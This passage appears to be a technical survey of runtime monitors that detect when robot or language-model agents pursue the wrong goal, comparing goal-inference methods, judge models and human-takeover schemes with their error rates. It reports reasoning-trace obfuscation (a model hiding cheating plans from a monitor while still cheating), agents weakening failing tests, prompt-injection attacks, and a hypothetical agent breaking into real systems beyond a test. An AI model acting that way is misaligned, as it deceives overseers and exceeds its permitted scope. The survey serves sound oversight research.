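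The largest gain came from a grid version of the park example. Given the first 20% to 40% of a run, every version of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. GRAQL, a baseline that uses reinforcement learning to learn the value of actions for each goal, had an F₁-score between 0.3 and 0.5. F₁ combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The result demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the gain would be in practice, because there were only two goals, the agent's preferred routes to them began in different directions, and GRAQL had no information about the preference.

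The six-goal MiniGrid test is more informative. In the "imperfect" runs, the agent made needless turns before each move. The table gives F₁-scores for GRAQL and two versions of GRAIL.

| Behaviour | Share of run seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, cloning | GRAIL, GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Imperfect | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Optimal | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
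| Optimal | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Behaviour cloning, with only seven demonstrations per goal, helped when the agent was imperfect but did worse than GRAQL when the agent was optimal. In PandaReach, where recognisers received just 2% of each run, GRAIL outperformed another baseline by as much as 0.4 when the arm's movements were noisy.

GRAIL's score is an average over steps, so a small difference between two goals looks the same after 5 steps as after 50, although the longer run provides much more evidence. If actions scatter around each policy's prediction with a known variance σ², the log-likelihood ratio of a rival goal g to the intended goal g* after T steps is T(S_g − S_g*)/(2σ²). This ratio accounts for the length of the run, and the monitor described above can use it directly.

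A VLA accepts many instructions, so the monitor can use it as a set of policies, but only if the instruction affects the action. The monitor would compare the probability of the current action under "shelve the red cup" with its probability under "shelve the blue cup". In Jiang and colleagues' tests of π0.5, the instruction usually didn't affect the action. When it doesn't, the two probabilities are nearly the same, so their ratio stays close to 1 whichever cup the arm approaches. Separate policies trained on verified runs for each cup would avoid the problem.

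### Inverse planning with language models

A language-model agent has too many possible actions for anyone to write down a value for each. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) addresses this with LAIP, a method in which a language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent wants and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

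In the main test of LAIP, a person looking for lunch walks towards a Japanese restaurant, sees that it is closed, turns back and eats at a Chinese one. The last action alone suggests a preference for Chinese food, but the whole route suggests that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, which was also available. Among 20 hypotheses, LAIP with GPT-4o gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when asked directly for the probabilities. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP's probability for the same ranking fell to 0.3%.

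Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten routes and compared their answers with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. When code did the arithmetic, all seven models' answers correlated significantly with the exact ones. No model's answers did when it received only a plain request or an instruction to think step by step. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may need less help with the arithmetic.

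On MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in a flat, LAIP raised GPT-4's accuracy on goal questions from 34.0% to 67.5%, compared with 74.0% for humans. The gain was much smaller when the person in the story had a false belief about where something was, with accuracy rising only from 42.7% to 46.6%.

The same procedure could monitor a coding agent. A language model would estimate how likely each command would be if the agent were repairing the failing test, and how likely if the agent were rewriting the module. Opening the test file fits both goals, so it would barely change the odds, while renaming a dozen unrelated functions would shift them strongly toward rewriting the module. LAIP makes a separate model call for each hypothesis at each step, so 20 hypotheses would require 20 calls per command. Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on short stories and simple environments,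 not on an agent drifting from its task.

### Uncertainty about what the person meant

So far the monitor has known the intended goal. In practice, a few demonstrations or a short instruction leave that goal uncertain too. If the estimates for the agent and the person are independent, the probability that their goals differ is

P(mismatch) = 1 − Σ_g P(agent pursues g) · P(person meant g)

Suppose the red cup stood on the left in all three demonstrations, and the monitor assigns a probability of 0.6 to the person wanting "the red cup" and 0.4 to "whatever stands on the left". Someone then swaps the cups, and the robot reaches left for the blue one. Based on its movements, there is a 97% probability that the robot's goal is "whatever stands on the left". The probability that its goal differs from the person's is 1 − (0.03 × 0.6 + 0.97 × 0.4), or 59%. Complete certainty about the robot's goal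 would raise this only to 60%, so further improvement requires better information about the person's goal.

Conversation is one source of information about a user's goals. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called GOOD that keeps a plain-language list of goals the user might have. A user might begin with "buy cake ingredients", later mention a vanilla cake for 12 and then rule out dairy. After each exchange, a language model adds new candidate goals and removes unlikely ones. One version ranks the remaining candidates by comparing them in pairs and estimating how often each one wins.

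Win rates can't serve directly as the probabilities in the formula above. They need not add up to 1, because two wordings of the same goal can both win most of their comparisons. A monitor would first have to merge duplicate goals and convert the rates to probabilities.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat an agent that just reread the conversation. Simulated users took part in the conversations and language models graded the results, so the results are weaker evidence of how GOOD would perform with real users. GOOD infers what the user wants rather than what the agent is doing, so it complements LAIP or GRAIL. It can also have the agent ask the user a question.

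### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Better data from the same setting doesn't solve the problem that Ng and Russell noticed. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward. They show that, for a class of noisily rational agents, the reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing behaviour under two different discount factors (the rates at which an agent discounts later rewards) or in sufficiently different environments. The second condition formalises the idea of moving the cups between demonstrations.

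A monitor can also tolerate some ambiguity. If two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every situation the robot will meet, it doesn't matter which is correct. The dangerous pairs are those that produce the same behaviour in the demonstrations but different behaviour later, as "this cup" and "whatever stands on the left" do.

Behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and how it turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the behaviour. In the formula for noisy choices, βQ equals (−β)(−Q), so the same actions fit both an agent that tends to choose what it values most and an agent with the opposite values that tends to choose what it values least. Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because absurd combinations of wants and irrationality can be about as simple as the sensible one. Observers need assumptions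 about rationality that they can't get from the behaviour alone.

Developers can partly learn how a robot's policy errs by recording it on tasks where its goal isn't in doubt, such as reaching for the only cup on a table, and measuring how noisy it is and what habits it has. This assumes that the policy behaves similarly when there are two cups. A monitor often doesn't need to tell a wrong goal from a mistake in order to stop the robot. If the demonstrator wanted the red cup and the robot reaches for the blue one, it should stop whether its goal is wrong or its camera is badly calibrated. The distinction matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to adjust the camera or retrain the policy.

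Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish abandoning a goal from misperceiving the environment in gpt-oss-20b. They had the model cross a grid to a goal square and used a small network to decode from its activations where it appeared to place itself, the walls and the goal. Across grid sizes, an average of 57.9% of its suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many apparent departures from the goal came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a suboptimal move would also be optimal on a random map, and the decoder identified only about 70% of the cells correctly.

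### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if none of them is right. Suppose the list contains only the two cups and the robot is heading for a plate midway between them. Its moves fit both cups equally badly, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1. The posterior for the red cup remains at 0.9, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Elhadad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL needs a closed list of goals, and each goal requires another policy. Language models can write longer lists, but Ma and colleagues' results show that accuracy depends heavily on the list including the right answer. They tested ranking methods on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidates were certain to include the correct answer, pairwise comparison found it every time, while simpler prompts found it in 56% to 63% of cases. When a language model had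 to generate the candidates, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, about as often as the same kind of model answering directly.

Bobu and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2020: estimating β along with the goal. If β is low for every goal on the list, the agent's behaviour looks nearly random under all of them, and the right goal may be missing. Suppose a robot arm can move left towards a blue cup or right towards a red one at each step, with a difference in value of 1. If the arm is after the red cup and moves right nine times out of ten, its estimated β is log 9, or about 2.2. If it is heading for a plate that isn't on the list, it alternates between left and right, and its estimated β is 0 for both cups. The drop in β suggests that the right goal may be missing, which the posterior over the two cups does not show.

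Baker and colleagues' experiment shows the same effect. Their fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind, so it could only treat detours as noise. It matched people's ratings best with β = 0.5, while the model that included goal changes did so with β = 2.0.

A low β can also mean that the robot is clumsy. If developers have already measured its normal β, a sudden fall is stronger evidence that the goal has changed, but it still doesn't show what the new goal is. The monitor again detects only unusual behaviour, so it may stop a robot that is taking a harmless detour around someone's arm.

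β can stay high even when one of the agent's goals is missing from the list of candidates. Arghal and colleagues placed a key in grids where the agent had no use for one. In one grid, two equally short routes led to the goal square, and the key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and Arghal and colleagues suggest it may have learned from games that keys are worth having. Taking that route adds no steps, so it looks perfectly rational for an agent that wants only to reach the goal square. Unless "collect the key" is on the list, neither the posterior nor β reflects the choice.

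## Judges that check a run against the instruction

A monitor doesn't need a list of goals if a second model, called an external judge, compares the run directly with the instruction. In the blue cup case, the instruction contains the word "red" and the video shows a blue cup, so the judge has enough information to notice the error.

A judge that checks a run against the instruction doesn't need access to the agent's activations, which a company that rents its model usually can't read. One judge can also serve many agents, because its input, an instruction plus a video or a log of commands, has the same form for all of them. If the judge writes text, it can give a reason for its alarm that a person can check. Sentinel uses a vision-language model as a judge of this kind, and it caught most of the smooth failures in the cloth task. AI companies run similar judges over the work of their own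 agents. The drawback is that the judge is a second model, which also makes mistakes.

### Progress from video and words

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a written instruction. Robometer builds on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. A learned marker follows each video frame in the input, and a small network uses the model's activations at that marker to assign a probability to each of ten levels of progress between 0 and 1. The estimate is the average of the levels, weighted by probability. Another small network estimates whether the task is complete. Each estimate depends only on the instruction and the frames so far, so Robometer can score a run before it ends.

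The training targets for progress are as follows:

- In a successful demonstration with T frames, the target at frame t is t/T.
- When the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the target is 0 at every frame, however skilful the robot.
- When part of a successful video plays backwards, the target falls as the robot undoes its work.

Robometer also learns from pairs of videos to predict which one fits the instruction better. This makes failed runs usable for training, since nobody has to label their progress at each frame. In scenes outside the training data, the average difference in final score between successful and failed runs was 0.08 with progress labels alone, 0.24 with comparisons added, and 0.32 once the training data also included failed runs.

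The zero target is meant to fix the main weakness of the progress probe, which may register steady progress towards the wrong goal as normal. If the instruction is "put the red cup on the shelf", a video of the blue cup being put there should score close to 0 throughout. Liang and colleagues checked this by scoring successful videos of unseen tasks against the correct instructions and against instructions for other tasks. Of the models they compared, Robometer concentrated its scores most strongly on the matching pairs of video and instruction.

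In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues used the scores as rewards to improve π0 on a real robot. RoboReward, a competing model, often ended attempts early by giving the full reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

The test of failure detection is less relevant to the blue cup because its failures were drops, spills, stalls and runs that stopped too soon. It used 100 runs of seven tasks on a real robot arm, and 70 of the runs failed. Robometer had the highest average F₁-score, 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.48 for a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty. It is hard to work out miss rates from these scores. If failures were the positive cases, a detector that flagged every run would score about 0.82, yet a baseline that flagged runs very freely scored 0.16. The calculation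 presumably treats successes as the positive cases or balances the two kinds of error in some other way.

Robometer also works from a sample of the frames, which Liang and colleagues say limits its memory of particular events in long tasks. It has no direct information about contact forces, so it could miss the crushed chips if the bag kept its shape. Its training videos end when the task does, so they give little basis for scoring a robot that clears the table and then carries on. A monitor could instead use the completion estimate to mark the end of the task and treat any further handling of objects as suspicious, though Liang and colleagues did not test this.

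### Mismatched instructions

*I-FailSense* focuses on detecting mismatches between behaviour and instruction. Half of its examples are the mismatched pairs of recording and instruction described earlier, and the other half keep the correct instruction. Both halves use competent recordings from the same pool, so a detector that ignored the instruction would do no better than chance.

The simulated examples come from CALVIN, a benchmark of 34 tasks such as lifting, pushing and rotating coloured blocks, with about 150 demonstrations per task and 11 wordings of each instruction. The real examples, 6,000 for training and 276 for testing, come from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

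The detector starts from a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It puts four moments of the run side by side in a single image and feeds this to the model with the instruction. The first training stage adapts the model to answer "success" or "fail". The next freezes the model and trains three small classifiers on its activations at different depths. Each classifier has one vote and the model's answer has two, so the classifiers can overrule the model only if all three agree.

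In simulation, I-FailSense judged 90.6% of runs correctly from one camera. Without special training, GPT-4o judged 57.6% correctly, and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, judged 68.0% correctly. I-FailSense missed about 13% of the mismatches and raised false alarms on about 6% of the correct runs. These two error rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, which treat success as the positive case.

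On the real recordings, the best version of I-FailSense was right 74.3% of the time, missing 21% of mismatches and wrongly flagging 30% of correct runs. Qwen2.5-VL, again without special training, was right 75.4% of the time, missing only 9% of mismatches but wrongly flagging 40% of correct runs. Either judge would interrupt a competent robot far too often to be used unattended.

*I-FailSense* also reports that the detector caught 89% of failures in a new simulator after training only on mismatches. About 85% of those failures were control errors, such as incomplete grasps, wrong rotations or actions in the wrong order. That test contained no successful runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The same kind of detector, trained only in simulation, caught 92% of mismatches in the real recordings but also flagged 68% of correct runs. Some of the 89% may therefore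 reflect a tendency to answer "fail" whenever the scene looks unfamiliar.

I-FailSense judges completed runs. Stopping a robot before it shelved the blue cup would require training on partial runs, where the video may fit both instructions equally well until the arm nears one of the cups. The paper's results are still the most direct evidence so far that a monitor can recognise when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal, because every bad example in the main tests is of this kind.

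### Auditing an agent's commands

A language-model agent leaves a text record, so an ordinary language model can judge the run. Most tests of such judges use prompt injection because it is easy to verify whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source security package LlamaFirewall, reads the user's request and the agent's reasoning and actions, then returns a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent has taken up a different goal. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a news report on the release, it detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless cases.

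Task Shield asks a narrower question about each step. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, describe the procedure:

1. A language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including the tool calls that the agent proposes. Instructions from the user become the list of goals.
2. For any other instruction e, the model scores how much it contributes to each user goal t. The score c(e, t) lies between 0 and 1.
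3. Task Shield adds up the scores, C(e) = Σₜ c(e, t), and flags the instruction if C(e) = 0.
4. If the flagged instruction is a tool call, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's goals.

The threshold is deliberately low because useful steps often contribute only indirectly. If the user asks the agent to share a budget, a search through recent files gets a middling score even though it shares nothing. An email to Bob when the user wanted to write to Alice should score 0. But if a coding agent fixes the failing test and then renames functions in the same module, each renaming might score 0.1 on the grounds that tidier code is easier to test. Every change would pass, even if together they rewrote the module, because the rule doesn't limit how much loosely related work an agent may do.

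Jia, Qin and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and judge. Under the strongest attack, Task Shield cut the attacker's success rate from 47.7% to 2.1% of runs and raised the share of user tasks completed from 50.1% to 69.8%. They don't report a false-alarm rate for the judge. With no attack, the agent completed 73.2% of tasks with Task Shield and 69.1% without it, so false alarms didn't visibly reduce task completion. The difference is four tasks out of 97, with one attempt each, which is too small to show that Task Shield helps ordinary work.

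The extra model calls these judges need are a further obstacle. *No More, No Less* (2026), which tests defences for command-line agents, had to make one extra call for each tool output and another for each instruction found in it. Its version of Task Shield left out the check on the agent's own messages because that would have added two calls to every command. Leaving it out is reasonable against prompt injection, where the attack arrives in a tool's output, but it is the most important check when the agent drifts without being attacked.

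### A cheap test before an expensive one

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supervises agents on a second attempt at a task they have failed. It checks the run against the original task and written advice about what went wrong the first time. It measures semantic distance first to reduce the number of model calls.

AgentTether converts this reference and the agent's current action into vectors that represent their meaning, and measures the distance between them. The threshold is lower for actions that could do more damage. It is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 by default and 0.55 for actions that only gather information. If a high-risk action exceeds its threshold, a language model checks whether the agent has drifted before AgentTether intervenes.

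When a tool returns its result, AgentTether also smooths the distance over recent steps, giving the newest one a weight of 0.3. In the usual form of such an average,

mₜ = 0.3dₜ + 0.7mₜ₋₁

where dₜ is the new distance. Suppose the average has settled at 0.30 and the agent then takes a step at a distance of 0.80. The average rises to 0.45, which is below the default threshold, and a second such step takes it to 0.56, which is above it. One exploratory step therefore passes, but at the stricter threshold of 0.35 the first would already have called for a check.

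Semantic distance is better at detecting a change of topic than a change of object. "Put the red cup on the shelf" and "put the blue cup on the shelf" differ by one word, so the distance between them may well be small. If it is below the threshold, the mistake is never passed to the language model. Closing the wrong one of two bank accounts could be missed in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues have good evidence that agents need supervision during a run. They gave agents advice at the start of 173 repeat attempts at customer-service tasks and recorded when the agent first violated it in each attempt. Agents were still following the advice after five tool calls in 71% of attempts, and after 13 calls in fewer than half.

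Adding the runtime checks raised the share of failed tasks that AgentTether repaired from 60% to 69%. On the banking tasks, 13 succeeded only with the checks and 3 only without them. The checks intervened an average of 29 times per task in the 3 they apparently spoiled, compared with 11 in the 13 they helped. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings made the agent reconsider actions it should have taken. Besides drift, AgentTether looks for repeated calls and omitted required actions, and most of the interventions in the helped banking tasks were reminders about omitted actions. Zhao and colleagues give no miss rate or false-alarm rate for the drift check, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

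### A profile of the agent's purpose

A user's request may fall outside the agent's purpose. A travel assistant that writes a user's essay follows the request, but the company that deployed it may object. Copty and colleagues therefore give the judge an intent profile, a structured description of the agent's purpose, permitted work, tools, data and limits. A language model writes the profile once from the organisation's policies, the role the agent fills and the developer's configuration. Where these conflict, the organisation's policies take precedence over the role, and the role over the configuration.

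The judge can then sort a request into one of four classes. A request with an explicit attack objective is malicious. Otherwise, it is benign if it fits the profile, abusive if it is a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, and out of scope if it doesn't fit but isn't such an attempt. Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. The F₁-score averaged over the four classes was 79% with the profile, compared with 45% when the same model received the raw policies and configuration. For out-of-scope requests, the score rose from 8% to 76%. The judge without a profile had most of the same information, so the improvement came largely from spelling out the agent's limits beforehand, even if another model did this.

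An agent may refuse a bad request, so classifying requests is not enough to detect drift. Copty and colleagues also gave several judges about 10,500 completed AgentDojo runs, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge. A run counted as bad only if the agent had completed the attacker's task. This is a better test of a changed goal than TaskTracker's, where reading the attacker's text was enough to count. The table shows AUROC and, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss and false-alarm rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

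| Judge's reference | AUROC | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request (AlignmentCheck) | 0.909 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Request and intent profile | 0.949 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| Request and raw configuration | 0.897 | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Request, with a generic prompt | 0.843 | 29.9% | 11.5% |

The profile-based judge has the higher AUROC, but AlignmentCheck would be more practical as it stands, because it raises far fewer false alarms for a slightly higher miss rate. AlignmentCheck's scores rank the runs hardly any better than its plain verdict does, since its AUROC is 0.909 and any judge with its two error rates has an AUROC of at least 0.90. That makes sense for a tool designed to answer yes or no, which Copty and colleagues modified to give a score. The profile-based judge has more to gain from a better threshold, and Copty and colleagues report that it does particularly well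 when the threshold is set for few false alarms.

Only 97 of the runs were free of attacks. In nearly all the "good" runs, the agent had resisted an attack or failed to complete it, so the false-alarm rates may be quite different in ordinary use.

A profile also cannot replace the instruction. A household robot's profile would presumably allow it to shelve cups of any colour and to clear tables, so the blue cup and the cleared table would both fit the profile. They are wrong only because they don't match the request. The profile helps with limits that people take for granted and leave out of their requests.

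### Long runs

Judges tend to miss details in long records and to overestimate success. Splitting the evaluation among several judges can help. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), separate judges assess criteria such as whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it followed its plan and whether each step made sense given the earlier ones. On 59 records of research agents, these judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked, while a single general judge found 154.

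The comparison measures only how many known errors the judges found. Using several judges creates more chances for false alarms as well as detections. On average, the specialised judges' scores agreed with human scores 73% of the time. These judges assessed finished runs, and applying the whole set after every command would multiply the cost that led *No More, No Less* to drop part of Task Shield.

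### When the instruction fits the wrong action

All these judges depend on a usable statement of what the person wanted. Vague instructions tend to cause unnecessary interruptions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) cites results for PAuth, a system that uses the task to determine which operations the agent may perform. In a test of 100 tasks, PAuth authorised all of them when their wording was refined, but only 71 in their original wording. Underspecified tasks needed the user's approval.

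In a more dangerous case, the instruction is clear, but the agent follows it where the person never meant it to. Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration error has connected the agent to the internet. The agent gets into another company's real systems, discounts the signs that they are real and continues the test.

The agent is still doing the kind of work it was assigned, so a judge that checks whether the agent has changed its goal could reasonably find that it hasn't. Task Shield would probably give each step a positive score, since breaking into a system contributes to a task about breaking into systems. For the same reason, the semantic distance between task and action would be small. The decision rules therefore suggest that all of these checks would miss the departure from the demonstrator's intent, but none of the tests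 above included such a case.

An intent profile could do better if it contained the rule "act only on systems inside the test environment", but the judge would then need information about where that environment ended. If it were given only the test instructions, it would start from the same false assumption as the agent, that everything within reach was simulated. It might weigh the contrary evidence more carefully than the agent did, but a list of permitted network addresses would be much safer. That list would have to come from outside the run, because even a very capable judge could not work it out from the instruction alone.

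Jia, Qin and colleagues used the same model as agent and judge, which may make shared misunderstandings more likely. Zhao and colleagues used a model from a different family for their checks so that no model assessed itself. Using a different model could help when an instruction is ambiguous, but if both models are given the same false description of a test, both can still treat it as true.

### When the reasoning leaves something out

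AlignmentCheck reads the agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. This can help a runtime monitor detect a change of goal before the agent acts on it, although the written reasoning can be incomplete.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a judge found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but went on cheating. A judge that read only the reasoning would have reported much less cheating. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning.

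The result concerns cheating on coding tasks, and agents could conceal a changed goal at a quite different rate. But any company that trains an agent to avoid a judge's alarms could run into the same problem, because the agent can avoid an alarm either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it.

Actions are harder to leave out of the record than reasoning. In the AgentDojo comparison, Copty and colleagues list the request, the tool calls and their outputs, the changes to the environment and the final answer as the evidence for every judge. AlignmentCheck caught 91% of the successful attacks there, apparently without needing the agent's private reasoning. An injected payment or email obviously changes the environment, though. A coding agent that weakens a failing test to make it pass also changes a file, but the judge has to read the change and understand why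 the test was there.

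## Asking a person for help at the right moment

The demonstrator is the final authority on what they meant, so one answer from them can settle a question that no amount of watching would. Similarly, the person who wrote a test can probably explain why it was there, even if a judge can't work it out. In the example with the swapped cups, a monitor could be sure of the robot's goal and still not know whether the person meant "the red cup" or "whatever stands on the left", but asking them would take only a few seconds.

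A robot that needs constant watching saves its owner little time, and someone who receives many needless requests for help may stop reading them carefully. A monitor should therefore send a request when the answer is likely to change what the agent does and there is still time to act on it.

### Who decides when the person steps in

Robot researchers first brought people into the loop to improve training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator encountered, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

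The DAgger algorithm runs the robot's policy and has an expert label each state the robot visits with the action the expert would have taken. It then adds these labels to the training data and retrains the policy. In some versions, the robot carries out the expert's action with some probability at each step, and its own action otherwise. Nobody has to judge whether the robot needs help, because the expert labels every state.

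Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this arrangement suits human experts badly. People steer by feeling the effect of their own actions, so a driver whose commands only sometimes take effect may overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot, takes over when they see fit and keeps control until they hand it back. Because they know what they meant, they can catch departures from it, including a smooth reach for the blue cup. But they have to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using the method where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

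HG-DAgger also records the policy's "doubt", the disagreement among several copies of the network, whenever the person takes over. It sets a threshold at the average of the most recent quarter of these values. In a driving simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. A signal like this could replace the person watching, at least for some kinds of error.

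ThriftyDAgger, from Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), is robot-gated and uses two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is again the disagreement among copies of the policy. Risk is 1 minus the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting for less. The robot requests help when either score crosses its threshold. The user sets a target rate for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the system sets each threshold at the matching percentile of past scores. Because each threshold can trigger requests at about that rate, the total can approach twice the target. In one simulation, novelty triggered requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%.

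Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers in a run, L is the time lost in switching and I is the number of actions the person takes each time. When switching is slow, a few long takeovers cost less than many short ones. ThriftyDAgger therefore returns control only when the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is well below the level that triggers a request.

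Ten people tried ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger with three simulated robots that had to thread rings over pegs. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with 7.9 takeovers, while the participants also played a memory game. With HG-DAgger, the participants watched the robots full-time, and the robots completed an average of 5.1 tasks with 10.6 takeovers.

Neither of ThriftyDAgger's signals is well suited to detecting that the robot is reaching for the blue cup instead of the red one. A practised reach isn't novel, and the risk score can reflect the error only if the success test used to train it specifies the red cup. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023) uses labels that are closer to intent. Its system treats the moments just before a person took over as failures, so the labels mark when someone disliked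 what the robot was doing. The system simulates 200 possible continuations, each 10 steps long, and requests help if they tend to look unfamiliar or resemble the moments before a takeover.

In the third round of training on a real robot, the robot and its supervisor packed coffee pods successfully in 92.5% of runs, compared with 57.5% using ThriftyDAgger. The predictions only roughly matched human judgement. Across four tasks, the system and the person both flagged between 21% and 32% of the steps that at least one of them flagged. Only one person supervised each task, so the labels may reflect that person's habits.

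### Reward-DAgger

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the newest robot-gated system, bases its requests for help on progress. It takes a reading φₜ between 0 and 1 from Robometer, the model that estimates progress from video and a written instruction. The reading doesn't depend on the policy's internals, so developers don't have to recalibrate the monitor when they retrain the policy after every round of corrections.

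The monitor looks at the readings through two windows. A short one is meant to detect a sudden loss of progress, as when the robot drops the cup, and a long one is meant to detect a stall, as when it repeatedly misses the grasp. In both, it computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which measures how consistently the readings rise or fall. For n readings without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

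where dᵢ is the difference between a reading's rank by size and its position in time. Take the readings 0.60, 0.58, 0.55, 0.51 and 0.40. Their ranks are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the squared differences add up to 40, and ρ is 1 − 240/120 = −1. A steady rise gives +1, and readings with no trend give a value near 0.

Ranks ignore the size of a change, so five readings that slip from 0.600 to 0.596 also give −1. The short window therefore has a further condition on the drop Δₜ, the highest reading in the window minus the current one. The robot requests help at time t if

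(ρ_short < −0.9 and Δₜ ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0

The short window covers 75 steps (about 4 seconds in the simulation), and the long one covers 225 (about 11 seconds). Neither can raise an alarm until it is full.

With these settings, the monitor responds more slowly than the word "sudden" suggests. If progress jumped from one constant level down to another, ρ would never go below about −0.87, so the readings have to decline over much of the short window to trigger a request. The long window is even slower because ρ tends to be positive while part of an earlier rise remains in it. A robot that stalls after steady progress may therefore go on for about 11 seconds before asking for help. Li and colleagues call the system reactive because it requests help only after evidence of failure appears, and they note that this limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

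After an alarm, the person controls the robot for the rest of the run. The system adds the person's actions to the training data and fine-tunes the policy once it has collected a fixed number of them.

Li and colleagues tested detection on four LIBERO-10 tasks, with 150 test runs of each. At its best setting for each task, the monitor reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, the highest of the six methods compared, which included ThriftyDAgger, logpZO and a version of SAFE. Alarms came later at higher accuracy. On failed runs, they came on average 18% to 22% of the way through the time limit at a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and 30% to 45% at 0.95.

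The settings also transferred fairly well between tasks. Settings chosen on three tasks together and applied to a fourth lost no balanced accuracy on average, though the alarms came about 7% later. Settings chosen on a single task lost an average of 5 percentage points in balanced accuracy on the other tasks.

Li and colleagues then used one group of settings from simulation on a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. A person provided 1,500 steps of corrections in each of two rounds. The table gives the robot's success rate when working without help, before training and after both rounds. Diff-DAgger, one of the baselines, requests help when a diffusion policy's own error measure is high for its proposed action.

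| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a red block on a blue one | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Pick up a marker and put it in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Put bread from a toaster in a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Remove a towel and screwdriver from a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Reward-DAgger did best on two tasks, tied with Diff-DAgger on the marker task and lost to ThriftyDAgger on the bread task. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the improvement in stacking is three extra successes and the loss on the bread task is a difference of one run. Reward-DAgger also improved the policy in every round on every task, which neither baseline did, and this result is more telling.

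### Return on human effort

Success rates alone don't show how much help the person had to give. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, introduced a measure called return on human effort for deciding which of many robots a few supervisors should help. It divides the robots' total reward by 1 plus the total human time, and the 1 prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Li and colleagues use a simpler version for single runs:

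ROHE = success rate with help / (1 + share of runs with takeover)

The reported value for stacking after two rounds is 0.643. With 20 runs, the only counts that give this value are 18 successes and 8 takeovers, since 0.90/(1 + 0.40) = 0.643. The takeovers were hypothetical. An annotator judged whether a person could still have rescued the robot when the alarm went off.

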